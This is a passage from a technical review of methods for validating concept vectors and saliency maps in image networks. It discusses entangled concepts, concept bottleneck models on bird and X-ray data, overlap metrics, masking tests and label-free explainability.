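A linear classifier can do better than the difference of means here. Suppose lipstick and makeup are unrelated within each group, and each number also has independent noise with a variance of 0.01. Linear discriminant analysis, the standard linear classifier for this case, divides each difference by the variance within the groups. That variance is 0.01 for the lipstick number and about 0.135 for the makeup number, since makeup also varies within each group. The weights are then 1/0.01 and 0.7/0.135, or about (1, 0.05) after rescaling.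 With a noise variance of 0.25, they would be about (1, 0.47), so the classifier's advantage shrinks when the codes are noisy.

*Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) compared the difference-of-means vectors for 13 attributes of celebrity faces. The vector for "attractive" correlated positively with the one for makeup and negatively with those for "male" and grey hair. The paper presents these results as consistent with human interpretation, which they may be, but they also mean that a map for "attractive" would partly be a map of makeup. We can't determine from the vectors alone whether the people who tagged the photographs associated attractiveness with makeup or whether the two merely happened to occur together in the photographs.

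Balancing gets harder with every added attribute. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) aims for the same number of images in every combination of the chosen attributes. With 3 attributes there are 8 combinations, but with 18 there are 262,144, more than the number of photographs in CelebA. The paper uses an image generator, which can produce more examples of rare combinations, and it reports that results worsen only gradually if some combinations remain too rare. A researcher with a fixed set of photographs has to choose a few attributes to balance. Balancing is still worthwhile for vectors from a linear classifier, such as those in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, because a classifier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

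### A horse detector trained without horses

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show how well a classifier can perform using attributes that merely accompany a concept. They studied ResNet50's internal responses to 148 kinds of objects. For example, they trained a linear classifier on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected images that this classifier wrongly labeled as containing horses, and used them as the positive examples for training a second classifier.

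Across all 148 concepts, the classifiers trained without the concept detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for sinks and toilets, which often appear in similar rooms.

Part of the 0.62 results from the method, because the first classifier selected the examples for the second, so it doesn't measure what share of an ordinary vector comes from irrelevant features. The 74% is more convincing, since it comes from new images. Given that result, well-separated histograms of concept scores, like those for smiles and hats, are weak evidence that a vector represents the named concept, though they are much better evidence when the concept is squares planted at random.

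*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares concept vectors with another kind of known direction, one trained on the whole dataset with correct concept labels. This reduces sampling error, but correlations in the dataset can affect the reference too. If lipstick and makeup go together in the full dataset, both vectors may mix them and still agree perfectly. Pairs of images that differ only in lipstick would reveal this mixing. The paper also found that models that classify images from a list of concept scores did about as well with random directions as with ordinary concept vectors, so good classification doesn't validate the vectors.

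Pahde and colleagues nevertheless recommend filter vectors for tasks where separation matters most, such as deciding whether an image contains a concept. Elisha and colleagues chose the difference of means for their ConEx maps because it is more robust to disturbances than an SVM.

### Red triangles

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examined what happens when concepts overlap in the training data. They wrote a program called Elements that draws images of small shapes and controls each shape's colour, texture, size and position. Using three versions of the data, they trained a network on each:

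- In E1, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
- In E2, only triangles can be red, but triangles can have other colours.
- In E3, every triangle is red and everything red is a triangle.

Nicolson and colleagues computed filter vectors for each concept and compared them. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in E1 and a small positive similarity in E2. In E3, the two vectors were almost as similar to each other as repeated estimates of the same vector. The researchers call such vectors entangled.

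The examples explain the result for E3. The positive images for a concept contain only shapes with that concept, so "red" and "triangle" both have red triangles as their examples. No method of computing the vector can separate two concepts that always occur together. Balancing can't help either, because the data contain no red squares.

Even in E1, the vector for "red" had a negative similarity with the vectors for "green" and "blue". A shape has only one colour, so "red" also means "not green" and "not blue". A map made with this vector could therefore have negative values over a blue shape, and taking absolute values would make that shape look important for "red".

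Entanglement also changed the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangle", the scores in E1 were high only for stripes and triangles, as they should be. In E2, the score for red was also high. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used the colour, because it recognised all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles. But the network could have used colour and still achieved perfect accuracy, since red reliably indicates a triangle in E2. A test with striped red squares, which E2 doesn't contain, would be more decisive.

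### Vectors that depend on position

A concept vector can also encode where the concept appeared in the examples. A convolutional layer has a separate list of responses for each position in the image, so a vector computed on the whole layer has a list of numbers for each position. Nicolson and colleagues call the Euclidean lengths of the vector's lists its spatial norms. If a vector has the numbers (3, 4) on the left and (0, 0) on the right, its spatial norms are 5 and 0, and the right side of the image can't contribute to the concept score.

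When the examples had stripes only on the left, the vectors had large norms on the left and small ones on the right. When the examples had stripes in all positions, the norms were even only after averaging over many vectors. Each vector was fitted with a different random set of negative images and had its own uneven pattern. A map made from one vector could therefore be brighter in some places by chance.

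They also trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left". TCAV scores for this class were high for "stripes on the left" but often not significant for "stripes on the right", correctly reflecting the class's dependence on position. Position dependence can therefore be informative if the researcher knows about it. It becomes a problem when a map is labelled "stripes" but the vector represents "stripes on the left", because the map may then be dark where the network represents stripes.

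Aligned portraits carry this risk because every mouth is in nearly the same place. Visual-TCAV avoids it by averaging its concept vector over positions, but a VAE's code usually has no positions to average over. One could shift the faces slightly and check whether the smile score still separates smiling faces from the others, although an encoder trained only on aligned faces may handle shifted ones badly for other reasons.

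### Vectors from different layers

A researcher who makes maps from a classifier also has to choose a layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors consistent if adding one in an earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the other in a later layer:

```
f(a + v1)  =  f(a) + v2      for every input
```

Here a is the earlier layer's response and f is the part of the network between the layers. A single ReLU is enough to make the vectors inconsistent. If v1 is 1, adding it to a = 1 raises the output from 1 to 2, but adding it to a = −2 leaves the output at 0. No single v2 can equal both changes. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent vectors exist only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats at intervals of v1, which is unlikely in a real network.

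Almost any network will fail such a strict definition, so the disagreements between TCAV scores are more worrying. In Elements, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score for "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in another, although classifiers could detect shapes with more than 93% accuracy in both. Nicolson and colleagues measured how well the layers agreed on the direction of an effect, from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement. If six of eight layers agree, the measure is 0.5. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ResNet-50, but 23% of cases in Elements and 14% in ResNet-50 were at 0.5 or below. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that different layers represent different components of a concept, and recommend computing vectors for several layers. If the resulting maps disagree, each may still be correct for its own layer.

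### The choice of negative examples

The images without the concept affect the vector as much as those with it. Nicolson and colleagues showed this for medical concepts, such as "regular vascular structures", in a network that detects melanoma. With random skin images as negative examples, the linear classifiers for these concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using images that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept raised the accuracy to between 60% and 75%.

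But the vectors for regular and irregular vascular structures then became more similar to each other than to those for the other concepts, although the two have opposite meanings. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative examples caused this. For a difference of means, the reason would be easy to see:

```
regular vector     =  average(regular)   − average(absent)
irregular vector   =  average(irregular) − average(absent)
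```

Both vectors contain the same subtracted average, so both partly represent the presence of some vascular structure. Subtracting the average of the irregular images from the average of the regular ones would remove this shared part. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither choice of negative examples gave medical vectors they could interpret. They recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts before relying on any of them, because an unexpected similarity can reveal a problem that accuracy doesn't.

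They also checked photographs with dark borders. The spatial norms for this concept were high only at the top of the image, which suggested that the vector didn't represent borders elsewhere. Randomly flipping the example images made the classifiers more accurate, but the norms remained uneven, so the examples were only part of the cause. The network itself seemed to represent dark borders differently depending on where they were.

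## Bird attributes compared with annotated body parts

People have marked the beak, wings and tail in thousands of photographs of birds, so researchers can check whether a map for "wing colour" falls on the wing. They have mostly done this with concept bottleneck models, which classify an image in two steps. One network scores named concepts, such as "red wing" or "hooked beak", from 0 to 1. A second network, usually very small, then chooses the class from those scores alone. A user can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see whether the class changes.

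In these models each concept has its own output, with weights learned in training, so they don't need a concept vector estimated from average codes. A map shows which pixels matter for that output. Training these models requires concept labels, which a VAE doesn't need.

The usual test dataset is Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Researchers who train concept bottleneck models on CUB use 112 yes-or-no attributes, most of them about a particular part, such as the colour of the tail. CUB also has an outline of each whole bird and a marked point for each of 15 parts, but no outlines of the parts.

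The attributes are labeled by species, so every picture of a species has the same 112 labels, even if the bird has turned its tail away from the camera. Male and female mallards share one list although they look very different.

### Scoring a map against an annotation

The pointing game depends only on whether the map's brightest pixel lies inside the annotated region. Intersection over union, or IoU, uses the whole highlighted area, which a researcher gets by choosing a brightness cut-off:

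```
IoU          =  pixels both highlighted and annotated / pixels highlighted or annotated
compact IoU  =  pixels both highlighted and annotated / pixels highlighted
```

*SL-CBM* introduced the compact variant to stop large maps from getting inflated scores. For example, suppose a bird covers 60 pixels and its wing covers 20 of them:

| Map for "wing colour" | Highlighted pixels | Of these, on the wing | IoU | Compact IoU |
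|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bird | 60 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Most of the wing and some of the back | 30 | 18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Small spot on the wing | 4 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The whole-bird map has a higher IoU than the small spot, but the spot has a perfect compact IoU, so a map with a high compact IoU may still miss most of the part. The pointing game counts the spot as a hit, and also the whole-bird map if its brightest pixel is on the wing.

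None of these measures works directly on the part annotations in CUB, because they are points and have no area. Researchers have instead measured the distance from the brightest pixel to the point, or checked whether the highlighted area contains the point.

### Maps for "wing" that cover the whole bird

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made saliency maps for several bird attributes. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. The maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three methods they tried (plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients). They chose photographs where the models had predicted the attribute correctly, so wrong predictions can't explain the result.

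The researchers judged the maps by eye, and averaging some of the maps could hide a relevant body part. "Wing pattern" has separate outputs for solid, spotted and striped, and they averaged the three maps. If the wing's pixels raise "striped" by 2 and lower "solid" by 2, the two effects cancel in a signed average. But the separate maps also covered the whole bird, so averaging was not the main reason the maps failed to single out the wing.

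Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) confirmed the finding in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's value back through the network and keeps the total constant from layer to layer. The maps again spread over the whole bird, and the eye was often among the strongest areas. Maps for different attributes of the same bird looked alike, although the network predicted attributes with about 97% accuracy.

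They also measured the distance from each map's brightest pixel to the marked body part. With layer-wise relevance propagation, this distance averaged around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. It was about the same with plain gradients and about a third longer with integrated gradients.

This result is poor. On average, two random points in a square of that size are 156 pixels apart, and a random point is 114 pixels from the centre. Birds tend to be near the middle of a photograph, so a method that always marked the centre might do as well as these maps.

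In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) report a more favourable result for a related kind of concept map. They measured correlations between the maps for different concepts to check whether the maps differed. Most correlations were weak, and the exceptions made sense, such as a strong negative correlation between striped and solid back patterns. But noisy maps also correlate weakly, and two distinct maps can both miss the back, so the test reveals little about whether the maps highlight the right body part.

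### The concept location metric

In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested maps made with concept vectors in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which adds concepts to an already trained classifier. They found each attribute's vector with a support vector machine and made the attribute's map from weighted feature maps, much as in Visual-TCAV.

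Their concept location metric highlights a fixed share of the image, the brightest pixels first, and counts a hit if this area contains the marked point. They matched 89 of the 112 attributes to one of 12 parts and left out those that concern the whole bird, such as size. For the top-ranked attribute in each photograph, the hit rates were:

| Share of the image highlighted | Ranked by contribution to the predicted class | Ranked by concept score | Randomly placed area |
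|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 39.2% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 54.5% | 50% |

The maps beat a randomly placed area by 5 to 14 percentage points. A fixed area in the middle of the image would be a harder baseline, and the study doesn't include one.

Some of these misses are hard to interpret because the bird lacks the attribute. The attribute that contributed most to the predicted class was among the bird's labelled attributes only 49% of the time. For one American redstart with a black throat, the top attribute was "white throat", and it isn't clear where the map for that attribute should be bright. When the researchers instead ranked attributes by concept score, the top one was present 84% of the time, but the maps were only slightly better at the smaller sizes, so missing attributes explain only a small part of the poor result.

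The vectors may explain more of it, since Pahde and colleagues found that vectors from a support vector machine often align poorly with the concept's true direction. Vectors computed from a difference of means might have worked better on the same classifier.

### Whole-bird maps have two explanations

A map for "red wing" that covers the whole bird may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network judges the wing's colour from the whole bird. Suppose w, b, r and t measure how red the wing, back, breast and tail are, from 0 to 1:

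```
network A:   score = w                      gradient = (1, 0, 0, 0)
network B:   score = (w + b + r + t) / 4    gradient = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4)
```

For a bird that is red all over, both scores are 1. If the four parts are the same size, a correct map of network A has all its brightness on the wing, and a correct map of network B has 25% of its brightness there. The overlap score would be higher for A, although both maps are correct. If a method gave the whole-bird map for network A, the map would be wrong but would get the same overlap score as the correct map of network B.

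Making the wing colourless distinguishes the two cases, because it lowers network A's score from 1 to 0 but network B's only to 0.75.

We have good reason to expect networks like B on CUB, because the species determines every label. A network that recognises a cardinal by its face can predict its wing colour perfectly without using the wing. When the wing is out of view, the network has to predict the colour from other cues, because the label stays the same.

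Joint training can add to the problem. The network learns the concepts and the final classes together, so a concept output can also carry other information that helps predict the class. Margeloiu and colleagues showed this with models that graded arthritis in knee X-rays from a single concept. Models given the concept's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their single concept output must have carried additional information. A saliency map of such an output could correctly mark places unrelated to the named concept.

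But the whole-bird maps also appeared with independent training, in which the concept network is trained without the final class labels. Margeloiu and colleagues thought existing map methods might be unsuited to these models, but the maps alone don't show whether they were right.

### Playing cards and chest X-rays

If the labels cause the problem, better labels should give better maps from the same method. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested this with pictures of playing cards. Each picture shows three cards, the concepts are the individual cards, and the class is the poker hand. They made three sets of 10,000 pictures:

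- In the random set, any three of the 52 cards can appear together.
- In the poker set, the hands are balanced, so some cards appear together more often than others.
- In the class-level set, each of six hands always consists of the same three cards. A straight flush, for example, is always the two, three and four of hearts.

They trained concept bottleneck models on each set and made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. They then measured what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the correct one. A map that spread positive relevance evenly across the cards would score 33%.

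For most cards in the random and poker sets, the share was between 70% and 80%. For an ordinary network with no concept labels, it was 30% to 40%. In the class-level set, the share was low for most cards, although the network predicted the cards with 99.99% accuracy. The two and the four of hearts appear only in the straight flush, so a network can predict either one from the other.

Three cards in the class-level set had a high share, but the share for the five of clubs was misleading. The four of clubs and the four of spades each appear in two different hands, and their maps marked the right card. The map for the five of clubs did too, but the maps for the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts also marked the five of clubs. A network can therefore get a good overlap score for one concept while using the same pixels for several. Comparing the maps for all the concepts in a picture would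 show this.

The card experiment shows that layer-wise relevance propagation can find the right object when the labels require the network to use it. The method's failure on birds is therefore less likely to come from a general inability to localise concepts. However, cards are easier to localise than bird parts because they are separate objects with printed symbols, whereas a wing joins the back and often has the same colour.

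Chest X-rays gave a less clear result. Furby and colleagues used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images, and treated 13 findings, such as "enlarged heart" or "fracture", as concepts. A program had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present. They compared models trained on these per-image labels with models trained on subsets in which every image had the same combination of findings. The maps for different findings in one X-ray were clearly different with per-image labels but looked much the same with the fixed combinations.

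Furby and colleagues also measured how much of each map's positive relevance lay inside outlines drawn by radiologists. The average was below 40% even for the finding with the highest share. Per-image labels did better for some findings, such as collapsed lung tissue, but the fixed combinations did better for "lung opacity". Furby and colleagues suggest that a network that uses one region for everything will score well on whichever finding is located there. Large outlines also contain more of any map by chance.

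The X-ray maps came from guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that failed the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues. The method was the same for both kinds of labels, so the difference between the sets of maps must come from the networks or the images, but the method could still have caused the low overlap. Positive and negative relevance also fell inside the outlines in nearly equal shares, which suggests that the maps hardly distinguished evidence for a finding from evidence against it.

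### Models that build the map into the prediction

Some newer models avoid separate map methods by making the map part of the calculation. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, describe a model called SEG-MIL-CBM that first cuts the image into segments. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, picks concepts that fit the image. Two other ready-made models then find and outline regions for those concepts. The trainable network computes concept values for each segment separately, gives each segment a weight and adds up the results. The class score is therefore a sum of contributions from segments:

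```
class score  =  sum over segments of  (weight of segment) × (class evidence from its concepts)
```

The evidence from a wing segment can't depend on the breast's colour, because the network processes each segment with the rest of the image removed. This rules out the behaviour of network B as long as the segments match the bird's parts. If a segment contains the whole bird, the ambiguity remains within that segment.

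On CUB, the model scored 56.0% on part localisation, against 4.4% for random pixels. Ranking the same segments by their raw CLIP scores gave 55.9%, so nearly all of the localisation came from the ready-made models. Eisenberg and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and rely more on tests that remove segments and measure how the prediction changes.

They also checked the concept names against CUB's attribute labels for individual photographs, using mean average precision, which is high when a ranking puts the bird's true attributes near the top. The model's concept contributions scored 18.4%, random attributes 11.2%, and a control that attached names to segments by their weights alone 17.1%. The names are better than chance, but a correctly placed segment can still have the wrong name.

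SL-CBM has a small layer that produces a map for each concept. It computes concept predictions from these maps and a summary of the whole image, so a prediction could depend on something that its map doesn't show.

Its evaluation used RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 images with outlines for 18 attributes, such as "horn" and "tail":

| Model | Source of the maps | IoU | Compact IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
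| Post-hoc model, ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 6.2% | 21.6% |
| Post-hoc model, vision transformer | Grad-CAM | 4.7% | 13.9% |
| CSS, a model based on CLIP | Grad-CAM | 17.1% | 39.3% |
| SL-CBM | Built in | 16.2% | 44.6% |

SL-CBM is slightly worse than CSS on IoU and better on compact IoU, as one would expect if its maps are smaller, and its training includes a term that encourages sparse maps. The paper's claim that SL-CBM surpasses the other models in localisation is true only for compact IoU. The comparison also changes both the model and the map method, so it can't establish whether CSS has learned worse concepts or Grad-CAM gives worse maps of them. Applying Grad-CAM to SL-CBM as well would have helped separate these explanations. On CUB, the paper reports only measures that need no annotations.

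### Masking the part itself

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested the models without maps. They covered the part that a concept refers to and measured how much the prediction for that concept changed. They then repeated the measurement, covering instead a non-overlapping part that a different concept refers to. If a network predicts the tail's colour from the tail, covering the tail should change the prediction a lot, and covering the head should hardly change it.

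They did this on CUB and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For COCO, they used ten kinds of objects as concepts, such as bowls and spoons, and covered each object's bounding box. They also made simple pictures in which every position holds either a triangle or a square. The table shows the average change in a prediction, on its scale from 0 to 1:

| Data | Model | Own part covered | Unrelated part covered |
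|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Shapes | Standard | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | Probabilistic | 0.384 | 0.329 |

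The label-free models get their concepts from a language model instead of human labels. The concept embedding models represent each concept as a list of numbers, and the probabilistic ones also represent uncertainty about the concept.

For birds, covering one part had nearly the same effect as covering another, so a map that highlights the whole bird could well be correct for such a network. For COCO, covering the object itself had about 1.5 times the effect of covering another object, so the standard model used the object's own region to some extent.

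The standard model did very well on shapes. If a network loses all information about a shape, its prediction for "square" takes some fixed value v. Before masking, the prediction was 1 for half the pictures and 0 for the other half, so the average change is (1 − v)/2 + v/2 = 0.5, whatever the value of v. The network therefore behaved as if it read each shape from the correct position.

### Objections to the masks

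The masks on CUB may not have covered the parts properly. Raman and colleagues masked each part by covering the pixels within 30% of the image's width of its marked point, except those closer to another part's point. This keeps the mask off neighbouring parts but can leave much of a large part visible. If the points for the wing and the back are 20 pixels apart, the wing's mask stops 10 pixels towards the back, even if the wing continues, and the back's mask covers the rest of the wing. Such errors would make the two averages more similar even for a network that uses only the wing.

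Raman and colleagues partly answered this by covering everything inside the circle for tail colour and tail shape, including neighbouring parts. They looked only at predictions with at least 75% confidence before covering. Larger circles had more effect, but even the largest did not change these predictions much, so poor coverage is a less likely explanation for the small changes in tail predictions. Using only high-confidence predictions also addresses the concern that the averages are small because most of the 112 attributes are absent from any given bird and their predictions start near zero.

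The colour of the mask is another difficulty. A black patch over a white tail removes the white, but it also looks like evidence for a black tail. If the tail is black, the patch may remove no colour information. Raman and colleagues repeated the test with patches in the average colour of the training images and found the same pattern. For example, covering the belly changed predictions about the back about as much as it changed predictions about the belly. However, these patches still introduce a colour, and either kind of patch makes an image unlike those in training.

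Covering one part at a time can also miss evidence that appears on several parts. Suppose a network predicts "red wing" if either the wing or the back is red. Covering just one of these parts on an all-red bird doesn't change the prediction, although the network uses both. Covering everything except the wing would show that the network uses the wing, because it would still predict "red wing", and a network that ignores the wing would not.

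Recolouring would test colour attributes more directly. If only the wing of a red bird is changed to blue, a network that uses the wing should switch to predicting "blue wing", while one that uses the whole bird should mostly keep predicting "red wing". The edited image still contains a complete wing, so this avoids the problems with a black patch, though that combination of colours may also be rare or absent in the network's training images.

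### Other measures of locality

Raman and colleagues use "locality" to mean that a concept prediction depends only on the smallest region sufficient to determine the concept. Masking is one of their three measures of it. The other two take the worst case for each concept:

```
leakage       =  largest change in the prediction when any pixels outside the
                 concept's region may change and those inside stay the same
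intervention  =  largest difference in the prediction between the image and
                 another real image with the same label for the concept
```

They average both over the concepts. Leakage is an adversarial test in which a program searches for the outside pixels that do the most damage.

They measured leakage on the pictures of shapes, where a shape in one position gives no information about the others. Networks with three to seven layers all reached perfect accuracy, but all had leakage of at least 0.4, and the seven-layer networks were above 0.9. Deeper networks had more leakage even when the number of weights stayed the same. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on adversarial images did not reduce leakage much below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

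The standard seven-layer model thus had a leakage of 1.000 but reacted to masks almost exactly as it should. A simple network can do both. Suppose the background has 1,000 pixels, each with the value 0.5. Half of them have a weight of 0.01 and half have −0.01, so together they contribute 0. The shape contributes −2, and the network turns the total into a prediction with the logistic function:

```
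original picture                         −2 + 0  =  −2   →  0.12
whole background black                   −2 + 0  =  −2   →  0.12
positive pixels at 1, negative at 0      −2 + 5  =   3   →  0.95
```

Masking the background had no measured effect on the prediction, but the adversarial search raised it from 0.12 to 0.95. These results can differ because masking tests the effect of covering one region in an ordinary picture, while leakage measures how much outside pixels could change the prediction in some constructed picture.

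If the shape in this example has 100 pixels with a weight of 0.05 each, the absolute weights in the gradient map add up to 5 inside the shape and 10 outside it. Two thirds of the map's total brightness then falls on the background, so the map has poor localisation, but it still describes exactly how the total responds to small changes in each pixel.

The measures can rank models differently. Concept embedding models (0.724) and probabilistic models (0.635) had lower leakage on shapes than the standard model, and Raman and colleagues recommend them partly for this reason. But in the masking test, these models reacted almost as strongly to an unrelated shape as to the correct one. Both results are valid, but the masking result is more relevant for judging a map of ordinary images.

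The intervention measure is easier to apply because it needs no annotated regions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the outside pixels. Two birds with the label "red wing" may have wings of different shades and sizes, so a large difference between the predictions for them could come from the wings themselves.

Raman and colleagues used this measure on networks trained with only some of the concept combinations in the data. Training on more combinations gave lower scores, which are better. With half of the combinations, the score was 0.06 for shapes and 0.14 for CUB and COCO. Removing combinations also removes training images, so some of the effect may come from the amount of data. The card experiment is better evidence on this point because its sets were equally large, although they differed in the number of cards.

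Raman and colleagues also give a formula for how well a network can predict an attribute without looking at it. Suppose there are s clues from other attributes. Each is present in at least a share β of the images and, when present, gives the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. Then some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most:

```
α + (1 − β)^s
```

The last term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With five clues, β = 0.5 and α = 0.02, the limit is 0.02 + 0.03, or about 5%, so a network could predict tail colour from the other parts with about 95% accuracy. CUB has many such clues because its 112 attributes occur in at most 200 combinations, one for each species.

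### When a poor overlap score counts against the map

A poor overlap score counts against the map if the network demonstrably uses the annotated part and little else. Combining Raman and colleagues' two masking tests with the one that leaves only the part visible gives three main cases:

| Part covered | Unrelated part covered | Only the part visible | Meaning of a map that mostly misses the part |
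|---|---|---|---|
| Large change | Small change | Prediction survives | The map is wrong |
| Small change | Small change | Prediction survives | The map is incomplete, because the part is one of several sufficient clues |
| Small change | Any | Prediction fails | The network relies on something else, and the map may be right |

The standard network for shapes seems to belong in the top row, although Raman and colleagues did not test it with only one shape visible. If a map of that network marked the wrong shape, the map would very likely be wrong. The bird networks belong in the middle or bottom row, but the available tests don't show which. A map that marks the whole bird would be reasonable for a network in the middle row, since the whole bird includes the part, and possible for one in the bottom row.

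The species labels, the masking results and the success of the same map method on cards suggest that the models cause much of the poor overlap on CUB, but they don't prove that the published bird maps are correct. Raman and colleagues, who masked parts, didn't score maps, and none of the groups that examined maps (Margeloiu, Furby, Aysel and their colleagues) masked parts. A map could cover the bird because the bird has more edges than the sky behind it, even if the network also happens to use the whole bird.

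When masking isn't possible, changing either the map method or the network while keeping the other fixed can still help. Furby and colleagues compared methods on the same bird network, so the extra distance with integrated gradients must come from the method.

*Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* varied both the encoder and the map method on CUB. One encoder was first trained to name the species and the other to write captions, and both were then trained to classify the birds. The maps were for the species, not for single attributes. With one map method, 69% of the map fell on the background for the species encoder and 61% for the caption encoder. With another method, the figures were 61% and 56%. The choice of method mattered about as much as the choice of encoder. The caption encoder had less of the map on the background with both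 methods, which makes a real difference between the encoders more likely, but a single figure of 61% could have come from either encoder.

The same reasoning applies to maps of faces. If a map for "lipstick" marks the eyes, computing the concept score after editing only the lips, and again after editing only the eyes, would show whether the map is wrong or the score does depend on the eyes.

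## Removing highlighted pixels and measuring the change

Raman and colleagues needed annotations because they chose which part of a bird to cover. A masking test doesn't need annotations if the saliency map determines what to cover. The researcher replaces the pixels that rank highest in the map, runs the network again and measures how much its output changes. If the map is faithful, replacing these pixels should change the output more than replacing the same number of random pixels.

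Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, applied this test to encoders trained without labels. They measured how far the whole latent code moved rather than the change in one concept.

### How far the code moves

Most importance methods explain a single number, but a latent code consists of many. Crabbé and van der Schaar get a single number by taking the dot product (or, more generally, an inner product) of the image's code with the code of an altered copy:

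```
g(x′)                  =  f(x) · f(x′)
importance of pixel i  =  its importance for g, calculated at x′ = x
```

Here f is the encoder, and x stays fixed while x′ varies. With plain gradients, this gives the formula for a concept saliency map, except that the image's own code replaces the concept vector. Large numbers in the code therefore get more weight than small ones. Combining the numbers this way may be inappropriate if each has its own meaning, as in the disentangled autoencoders that the paper also examines.

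For the earlier encoder z = (x1 + x2, x3) and the image (0.2, 0.2, 1), the code is (0.4, 1), so the label-free gradient map is (0.4, 0.4, 1). Integrated gradients with a black starting image gives (0.08, 0.08, 1), which adds up to 1.16, the squared length of the code. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove the same result, up to a constant that depends on the starting image, for any method whose importances add up in the ordinary case.

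They tested three networks:

| Data | Network | Numbers in the code | Replacement for masked values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits of 784 pixels | Autoencoder trained to remove noise | 4 | Black |
| ECG5000, heartbeats of 140 time steps | Autoencoder trained to reconstruct normal heartbeats | 64 | The average normal heartbeat |
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | SimCLR, trained to give two altered versions of a photograph similar codes | 512 | A blurred copy of the photograph |

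They compared label-free versions of plain gradients, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and DeepLift with a control that chose pixels or time steps at random. For each method, they masked more and more of the top-ranked values and measured the distance between the original code and the new one. The distance rose sharply with the first few values and more slowly after that. The distance was significantly larger than with random masking, and integrated gradients did best on all three networks.

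The random control is weak for the digits. Most pixels in MNIST are already black, so painting random pixels black often changes nothing. Integrated gradients gives these pixels a score of zero because it multiplies by the difference between the pixel and its replacement. Plain gradients lack this factor, so integrated gradients may do better partly because it uses the same replacement values as the test. A fairer control would choose randomly among the pixels that masking changes.

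By definition, the label-free gradient shows which pixels lengthen the code, whereas the test measures how far the code moves in any direction. Suppose a pixel has value x = 0.5 and the code is (x, 1 − x). The gradient is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, but blacking out the pixel moves the code from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), a distance of 0.71.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared label-free maps from four encoders trained on the digits, one each to reconstruct them, remove noise, fill in missing pixels and classify them. The correlations between the encoders' maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. This suggests that the training task affects the map, but they don't report the correlation between maps from two encoders trained separately on the same task, which would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

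### A version for one concept

A large change in the whole latent code after masking doesn't validate a saliency map for "smiling". Suppose the concept vector is (1, 0). If masking shifts the code by (0, 5), the concept score changes by 1 · 0 + 0 · 5 = 0. A shift of (1, 0) is only a fifth as long but changes the score by 1.

The three-pixel image shows how the test can prefer the wrong map. The concept vector is (1, 0), so the correct concept map is (1, 1, 0):

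| Pixels painted black | New code | Distance moved | Drop in the concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.4, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Pixel 3 | (0.4, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Pixel 1 | (0.2, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pixels 1 and 2 | (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A map that marked only pixel 3 would win the test of the whole code, although that pixel has no effect on the concept.

The change in the score equals the length of the concept vector, times the length of the shift in the code, times the cosine of the angle between them. A small shift therefore can't change the score much, but a large shift may not change it much either. In a code with 400 numbers, for example, a shift of length 5 in a random direction would typically change the score for a concept vector of length 1 by only about 0.25.

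The concept-specific test therefore tracks the score:

```
drop(M)  =  c · f(x)  −  c · f(x with the M top-ranked pixels replaced)
```

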